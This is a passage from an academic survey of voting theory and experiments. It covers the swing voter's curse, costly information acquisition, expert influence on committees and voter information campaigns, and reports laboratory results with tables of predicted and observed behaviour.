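No published theorem covers a large election in which a politician designs the evidence and voters then decide how much to investigate, knowing that a single ballot rarely matters. Heese (2020), in *Essays on Information in Politics and Social Decisions*, treats persuasion and voters' attention in separate chapters with separate models. Montes (2025), in *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition*, comes closest in generality, with a model of public disclosure to several inattentive players. He shows when the sender has a best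 message and gives an example where there is none, but he does not study elections.

The largest gap in the research concerns private messages. Heese and Lauermann's scheme works even on voters with no evidence of their own, but their theorem does not cover voters who respond to a message by investigating. As with the decision to turn out, voters who receive message a or b have little reason to investigate because they expect a lopsided result, while those who receive message z may have more. Nobody has worked out whether the scheme would still work if voters could investigate after receiving their messages.

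## What experiments with voters show

The models assume that voters consider what a tie would imply, gather information when it is worth the money or effort, and draw correct conclusions from what politicians tell them. Economists have tested these assumptions mostly in laboratories, where they know which policy was right and what each voter had seen. In a typical experiment, students earn money if their group correctly guesses which of two jars the computer has picked. Each student may first see a ball drawn from that jar. The jar represents the state and the ball represents the signal.

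### Reasoning about ties

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the strategic theory of juries. Their juries had three or six members, convicted by majority or by unanimity, and in some treatments deliberated before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors whose own signal pointed to innocence voted to convict, roughly as the theory predicts. When signals are right 70 percent of the time, these jurors should in theory vote to convict about 65 percent of the time in a jury of six, compared with 31 percent in the earlier example of three jurors.

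The verdicts fitted the theory less well. In the strategic model, a six-person jury convicts 19 percent of innocent defendants under a unanimity rule and 7 percent under a rule that needs four votes. In the experiment, juries under unanimity convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries. Small mistakes can produce this reversal, because a single vote to acquit blocks a conviction under unanimity. If jurors with an innocent signal voted to convict 50 percent of the time instead of 65 percent, the model's rate of convicting innocent defendants under unanimity would fall from 19 to under 8 percent.

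Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained both the votes and the verdicts with a quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, people choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes, especially mistakes that lower their payoff only slightly, and everyone takes others' mistakes into account.

Later experiments found strategic voting in other settings. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015), jurors voted strategically even though they weren't told how reliable their signals were. In *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2014), voters received free signals. Theory predicts that people may vote against their signals when they have to vote, but follow them when they can abstain, and the results strongly supported this prediction.

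The swing voter's curse is a harder test because people must give up their vote or cast it for the side they think is probably worse. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey first studied it with committees of seven independents. According to *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), voters adjusted for the curse, though not completely, and turnout, margins and accuracy closely followed the predictions.

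Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey then tried larger groups in *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections* (2007). They had 17 or 21 students at New York University vote as independents, alongside 0, 6 or 12 partisans who always chose A. Each independent had a 25 percent chance of learning for certain which policy was right, and those who learned it voted for that policy 99 percent of the time. The table shows what the others did when there were 21 independents and A had a 5/9 probability of being right.

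| Partisans for A | Vote for B: predicted | Vote for B: observed | Abstain: predicted | Abstain: observed | Vote for A (predicted: none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 100% | 88% | 10% |
| 6 | 32% | 35% | 68% | 54% | 11% |
| 12 | 69% | 62% | 31% | 21% | 18% |

When 12 partisans supported A, 62 percent of uninformed voters voted against it, even though they had reason to think it was the better policy. Voters who simply followed the odds would have chosen A regardless of the number of partisans.

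Election results differed from the theory much more than individual votes did. Without partisans, the right policy won at least 98 percent of the time. With 12 partisans for A and an even prior, it won only 27 percent of the 15 elections in which the partisans were on the wrong side, while the theory predicted 93 percent. (The draft places these failures in the state where A is right, but the partisans and informed voters agree in that state, so the labels must be reversed.) Of the 21 independents, about 5 know the state and 16 do not. In equilibrium, about 11 of the 16 uninformed independents vote for B, so B beats A by 16 votes to 12 when B is right. In the experiment, fewer than 8 of them voted for B and about 3 voted for A, so A won by about 15 to 13.

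These errors matter for Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theorem, which requires voters to offset the partisans in almost exactly the right proportion. Subjects fell short even though, unlike real voters, they knew how many partisans there were. Battaglini and colleagues also noticed slightly more votes for A in the large groups than in the small ones and left open whether the trend would continue.

It is also unclear whether the subjects were reasoning about ties. Their behaviour changed sharply as soon as the number of partisans changed, so they did not need long experience to adjust. But someone who sees twelve votes on one side may want to balance them without asking what a tie would reveal. Esponda and Vespa (2014) concluded from a different voting experiment that people find it particularly hard to update their beliefs on the assumption that their vote is decisive. People may therefore vote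 as the theory predicts only when a simple rule of thumb leads to the same vote.

In *Do Shareholders Vote Strategically?*, Maug and Rydqvist (2009) studied real votes on management proposals at American companies, some of which needed larger majorities than others. Shareholders adjusted their votes to the majority required, as strategic voters would. This evidence is weaker than a laboratory result because researchers cannot see what each shareholder knew, and managers may bring different proposals to a vote when the required majority is larger.

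### Buying information

In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) tested the committee models in which each member can buy a signal of fixed quality. They put 368 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh into groups of 3, 7 or 13 and randomly regrouped them in each of 25 rounds. Everyone had to vote. A correct group decision paid each member 100 points, worth a dollar, and a signal cost 5, 8 or 25 points. Subjects earned about $24 on average for an hour.

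With these payments, a signal that is right 70 percent of the time is worth 20 points times the chance that the other members' votes tie. In a group of three where both other members buy, it is worth 8.4 points, so buying at a price of 8 is slightly better than not buying. In a group of seven it is worth at most 6.3 points, so nobody should buy at that price.

| Group size | Signal is right | Price | Buy: predicted | Buy: observed | Group is right: predicted | Group is right: observed |
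|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 3 | 70% | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 3 | 70% | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 7 | 70% | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 7 | 70% | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 13 | 70% | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 100% | 8 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 7 | 100% | 8 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

When signals were perfect, the theory predicted behavior well. People bought less information in larger groups, and accuracy fell from 99 to 95 percent. When signals were noisy, people bought less information than predicted in small groups and more than predicted in large ones. Free-riding barely increased with group size, so larger groups were more accurate, as in Condorcet's original theorem and contrary to the models with costly information.

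Voters bought more information than was in their own interest, but this helped the group because information is a public good. In groups of 13, members earned about 72 points a round after paying for their signals, compared with 50 if nobody had bought one. Given what the others were doing, a signal was worth about 3.7 points to its buyer but cost 8.

One explanation is that people treat the decision as theirs alone. That cannot explain the purchases at 25 points, since a signal is worth only 20 points even to someone who decides alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues favour a quantal response equilibrium in which people are also averse to risk. The mistakes cost little, with the buyer in the group of 13 losing about four cents a round. Behaviour also varied widely between sessions with identical rules. In groups of seven facing a price of 8, the share who bought ranged from 34 to 75 percent.

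Other experiments let groups decide together how much to learn. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, found that subjects collect too much information when they must fix the amount in advance. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, compared what people would pay for information when deciding as a group and when deciding alone. As their theory predicts, people valued information more in the group when members disagreed beforehand, and less when members would disagree after learning the facts.

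Some groups prefer not to learn information even when it is free. Suppose a committee of three decides on a reform by majority vote. One member always wants the reform, a second gains 1 from it in state α and loses 2 in state β, and a third gains 1 in β and loses 2 in α. The states are equally likely. If the committee learns the state, the member who gains joins the first in voting for the reform, so it always passes, and the second and third members each expect to lose 0.5. If the committee doesn't learn the state, those two vote against the reform and it fails, so they prefer not to learn. Ginzburg and Guerra (2017), in *When Collective Ignorance is Bliss*, proved that a committee votes against learning whenever its independent members are more divided than its partisans, and confirmed this in the laboratory.

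None of these results tests Martinelli's theorem directly. The theorem depends on the cost of the first small improvements in information, but most of the experiments sell a signal of fixed quality at a fixed price. It also concerns electorates in which one voter's information is worth a fraction of a cent. People in groups of 13 learn more than they should, which is encouraging for large elections, but we can only guess whether they would do so among a million voters.

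### Voting without information

The swing voter's curse implies that uninformed members of a group with common interests should usually abstain if they can. Suppose one member of a group of three has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and the other two know nothing. The group is right 70 percent of the time if those two abstain, but only 60 percent of the time if they vote at random.

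In *The curse of uninformed voting*, Großer and Seebauer (2016) let members of groups of three or seven buy an imperfect signal, and compared compulsory with voluntary voting. Subjects bought signals more often when they had to vote. But uninformed voting was common even when they could abstain, and groups did poorly under both rules.

Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017), in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, found the same pattern in Mexico City, in groups of three or seven that decided by majority or unanimity. Subjects could buy a signal that was right two thirds of the time. Its price was set at random for each person, up to a tenth of the value of a correct decision, and each subject knew only her own price. Under majority rule, the standard theory predicts that people with low prices buy a signal and vote according to it, while everyone else abstains. It predicts that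 56 percent buy in groups of three and 39 percent in groups of seven. It predicts fewer buyers under unanimity, where one vote for the status quo is enough to keep it.

People bought more signals under majority rule than under unanimity, and under unanimity they partly offset the advantage of the status quo. But they bought fewer than predicted, and many voted without information. Some uninformed voters chose the status quo under unanimity, where one such vote overrides everyone else's. The people most likely to vote uninformed were the least likely to buy a signal.

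Elbittar and colleagues explain both habits by supposing that some people trust their hunches. Someone who feels 70 percent sure of the answer when the odds are even sees little reason to pay for a signal and no reason to abstain. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent of subjects had this bias, and that people made random mistakes 20 to 25 percent of the time.

This kind of bias removes the benefit of a larger group. In the standard equilibrium under majority rule, a group of three is right 67 percent of the time and a group of seven 71 percent. If half of all voters follow hunches, both groups are right about 60 percent of the time. (The paper gives 51 percent for the group of seven, but its own equations and learning rates imply about 60.) Unbiased members learn more, but not enough to make up for the others.

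Hunches cannot be the whole explanation, because people also vote uninformed when they have nothing to base a hunch on. In *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, Meyer and Rentschler studied voters who want different things. In each of 50 rounds, 15 students at Utah State University formed groups of five, and each drew a position from 1 to 100. Option A led to a random policy from 1 to 50, and option B to one from 51 to 100. A subject received 100 points minus the distance between her position and the winning policy. Voting cost 2 points. The options looked identical unless she paid 3, 9 or 15 points to find out which was which. Subjects earned $23.87 on average across the 24 sessions.

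In theory, compulsory voting leads to more learning when information is cheap and less when it is expensive. When everyone must vote, the uninformed choose at random, and the other four votes are tied 37.5 percent of the time. The most extreme voters, for whom the right option is worth 50 points, would then pay up to 0.375 × 0.5 × 50 = 9.4 points for information. At a price of 9, only roughly the outermost tenth of voters at each end should buy it, and at 15 nobody should. When voting is voluntary, the uninformed should abstain. If nobody else votes, a single informed vote raises the right option's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. That is worth 25 points to an extreme voter, so some should buy information even at 15.

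| Price of information | Who should learn more | Who did learn more | Uninformed who voted when they could abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Compulsory voters | Compulsory voters | 15% |
| 9 | Voluntary voters | No significant difference | 18% |
| 15 | Voluntary voters | Voluntary voters | 20% |

Between 15 and 20 percent of uninformed subjects paid 2 points to vote at random. Their votes made ties less likely, which made information less valuable to everyone else, so the reversal came only at a higher price than predicted. Meyer and Rentschler first ran sessions only at prices of 3 and 9. They fitted a model with noisy choices to the results, used it to predict the reversal at 15, and confirmed the prediction in 12 more sessions. This successful prediction is better evidence for the model than a good fit to data already collected. The model also explains why moderate voters bought more information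 than they should have and extreme voters bought less.

Großer and Seebauer suggested that some people may feel they ought to vote. That motive could apply here too, and it would probably be stronger in a real election, where voting is a civic duty, than in a laboratory game about options labelled with question marks. Meyer and Rentschler conclude that compulsory voting probably leads to a better-informed electorate unless information is quite costly. They measure how many people learn and do not examine whether the electorate makes better choices.

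### Following an expert

Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert information and majority decisions*, gave each committee member a private signal and showed all members the same expert opinion. The expert was more reliable than any one member but less reliable than the members' signals combined. In theory, there is an equilibrium in which the committee uses both sources and decides better than it would without the expert. In the laboratory, the expert had too much influence, and the committees made poor use of their members' private signals.

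Suppose each of 15 members has a signal that is right 65 percent of the time and the expert is right 70 percent of the time. If the members vote on their own signals, the majority is right about 89 percent of the time. If they all follow the expert, the group is right 70 percent of the time. The expert's opinion is only as informative as about 1.4 members' signals, so it should do little more than settle close votes. But a member whose signal contradicts the expert should still think the expert is 56 percent likely to be right, so if all members vote sincerely, they all follow the expert.

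Members can therefore make this mistake without being lazy or too deferential to authority. Each may be weighing the evidence in a way that would be correct if she were deciding alone. Strategic voters would sometimes vote against the expert so that the group's own information still affected the outcome. The result fits Gradwohl and colleagues' assumption of sincere voting better than the strategic theorem, under which public evidence only changes the prior and a large electorate still chooses correctly. These committees are far smaller than the theorem's large electorate, but their members already do not vote as it requires.

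The expert in this experiment has no stake in the result. A sender with a stake could use the same tendency, since one public message slightly stronger than anyone's private evidence would win over a group of sincere voters.

### Testing private messages

We know much less from experiments about senders who design evidence. No published experiment appears to have tested the private-message schemes on groups of voters. *Social Media, Misinformation, and Voting Decisions* describes a closely related laboratory election in which subjects buy information about the state, choose which group members to follow, and can post about what they bought to their followers. Voters have partisan interests, so a post may come from someone who wants to influence the result. But each subject is both a source and a voter, and nobody commits to a rule for sending messages, so the experiment tests communication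 among voters more than persuasion by a politician.

If a correct decision earns 100 points, a voter in the three-voter scheme gains at most about 0.2 points by obeying the advice. Subjects in the Pittsburgh experiment regularly made mistakes that lost them 4 points, so an incentive twenty times smaller would hardly affect people who behave like them.

Mistakes matter differently in Heese and Lauermann's scheme for large electorates, where almost everyone votes against a true message. If 40 percent of nonpartisans in the earlier 101-voter illustration vote on hunches, half for each policy, the election is less lopsided when the messages are true, so a tie is weaker evidence that a message is false. With 101 or 201 voters, a strategic voter should then trust her message instead of voting against it. With 301 voters, she should vote against it again, because a tie is stronger evidence in a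 larger electorate.

A laboratory could run the smallest of Heese and Lauermann's examples, which has 11 voters. Its empty case, in which most people get an uninformative message, occurs about once in 15 elections. A subject would see it only once or twice in 25 rounds, so she would have little chance to learn from experience that a tie suggests the empty case, and would have to reason it out. In the swing voter's curse experiments, people could get roughly the right answer by voting to offset the partisans, but no similar rule of thumb leads a voter to interpret a message as meaning the opposite of what it says.

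### Information campaigns in real elections

Field experiments have tested whether giving voters facts changes how they vote. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) reports seven coordinated randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda. Independent teams gave randomly chosen voters nonpartisan information about politicians' performance before an election. The teams agreed on a joint analysis in advance, so that nobody could choose the method after seeing the results. Overall, they found no evidence that such campaigns affect how people vote, on average, either among voters for whom the news was better than expected or among those for whom it was worse.

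A later comparison suggests caution about experiments with no real vote at stake. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined the results of experiments that told voters about corrupt politicians. Corruption lowered a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points in surveys where people chose between hypothetical candidates, but had about zero effect in field experiments during real elections.

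A null result has several possible explanations in these models. The news may have been too weak to change votes, or it may have won some votes and lost others. Strategic voters may also have offset its effect, as they do with a public message in Heese and Lauermann's model. But they do so because the message changes what a tie would mean across the whole electorate. If a campaign reaches only a small part of a constituency, the chance of a tie hardly changes, and the voters it reaches have nothing to offset. Strategic voting is therefore a poor explanation for null results where few voters were treated.

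The trials cannot test whether elections aggregate information, because nobody knows which candidate an informed majority would have chosen in a real election. They also do not show how much people would learn by themselves, because the campaigns gave them the facts. They bear most directly on Downs's remark that citizens may not absorb even information they can obtain without effort or expense. A voter who receives a leaflet or a video does not have to search for the information, but she still has to read or watch it, believe it and remember it on polling day.
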